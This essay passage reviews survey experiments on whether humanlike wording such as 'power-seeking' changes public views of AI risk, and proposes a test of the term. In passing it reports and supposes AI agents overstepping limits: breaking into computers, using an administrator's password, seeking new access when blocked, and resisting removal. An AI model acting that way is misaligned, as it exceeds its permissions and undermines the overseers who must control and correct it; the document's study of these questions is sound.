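Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They surveyed people in the US with no background in computer science, before and after each person read seven or eight pages about AI. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read about either language models or recommendation systems, described in either humanlike or neutral terms. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

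The wording made little or no difference. In the combined results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The answers about humans losing control of AI were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had the kind of effect the team assumed.

For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Readers' agreement that humans might lose control was about 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale after the humanlike version than after the neutral one. For recommendation systems, it was about 0.06 points lower. The team considered half a point a small but meaningful effect.

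The remaining 97 people read articles warning about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower and their confidence in safety testing 0.32 points lower. One of these articles discussed power-seeking, but everyone in the group read the same wording, so the result doesn't isolate the term's effect. It does suggest that a text's claims about AI matter more than whether it uses humanlike verbs. Content can also shift opinion the other way. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a survey of 2,142 Americans, found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation.

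An earlier study, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), tested whether humanlike descriptions affect trust. It gave 954 people pairs of fictional products, one described in humanlike terms and the other in neutral ones, and asked which they would trust for their own use. People chose the humanlike description 2,544 times and the neutral one 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The humanlike wording did better for some products, such as personal assistants, but there was no overall effect. Even a clear effect on trust would have been hard to apply to "power-seeking", which is more likely to make people trust a system less.

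#### Describing a system as autonomous

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect on perceived harm. Its four experiments included 2,702 people in total, and three of them varied whether an imaginary assistant called Corion was autonomous. In one version, Corion couldn't turn itself on. In the other, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations.

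In the first experiment, people who read about the autonomous Corion rated AI about half a point more harmful on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations. The effect was about 0.24 standard deviations in the next experiment that varied autonomy and 0.11 in the largest one. Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments.

These readers were reacting to different facts about Corion, and a system that changes its own goals may well deserve more caution than one that can't turn itself on. The result would apply to the term "power-seeking" only if it made readers believe a system was autonomous. In that case, the term might make AI seem slightly more harmful without changing which policies people support.

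#### Who gets the blame?

Wording might also affect whom people hold responsible. *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (Petersen, 2025) found that describing an AI system as the one performing an action can make readers hold it more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) raises the concern that such language draws attention away from developers and institutions. For example, if a company reports that its agent "sought power" by using an administrator's password, readers may not ask who left the password where the agent could find it. However, Hou and colleagues found evidence against humanlike wording having any effect on how responsible people considered the AI system, so the question remains unsettled.

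#### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments compared "power-seeking" with another name for the same behaviour. The term attributes a motive that many people dislike, so it could have a stronger effect than a verb such as "think". Hou and colleagues point out that small effects might build up over years of exposure, which a single session can't measure. They also excluded people with a computing background, although McDermott was mainly worried about researchers.

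Researchers could test the term's effect directly by giving all participants the same record of an agent gaining access to 40 computers. Some would read that it "sought power", some that it "sought options", and the rest only that it gained access. All would then estimate how likely the agent was to resist removal. If the first group gave higher estimates, the term would be leading people to a conclusion that the record doesn't support. Including AI researchers in the sample would show whether familiarity with the technical definition prevents this. The experiment would also test Summerfield and colleagues' suspicion that frightening descriptions make ordinary confusion look sinister.

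### When neutral wording misleads

Bland wording can make people underestimate a system. Suppose an engineer reads that "a process opened connections to 40 computers" and closes the connections, as she would after a fault in an ordinary script. If the process is an agent that looks for another route whenever someone blocks one, it may soon be back in the network. The description "the agent is seeking access" would have warned her to expect this.

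Similarly, Anthropic revised its account of its models' break-ins and blamed recklessness. The revised account sounds more human than the first, but it fits the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 better.

McDermott's advice to name a program after its mechanism is also hard to follow for large neural networks, because nobody understands their mechanisms well enough, so a name based on behaviour is often the best available. "Keeps looking for access after someone blocks it" is longer than "power-seeking", but an engineer can see from it what behaviour to watch for and can test whether the description is true.

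### What a biased belief leaves open

Even if future experiments show that the term "power-seeking" frightens people, it wouldn't follow that AI systems are safe. Someone with a phobia may believe that every spider in the house is venomous, and occasionally be right about one. Since they would be just as afraid of a harmless spider, their fear isn't evidence either way, and they would need to identify the species to find out.

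The same applies to the charge of anthropomorphism. If people fear AI because they imagine it as an ambitious human, we can learn little about AI from their fear, but that doesn't weaken the argument from the usefulness of power.

Someone who discovers this kind of bias should remove its effect and keep whatever the evidence supports. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent will resist removal, and the word "power-seeking" alone raises that estimate to 20%. Once the reader notices this, they should return to 10% rather than drop to zero. If the agent then resists removal in eight out of ten realistic tests, the estimate should rise far above 20%, whatever the behaviour is called.
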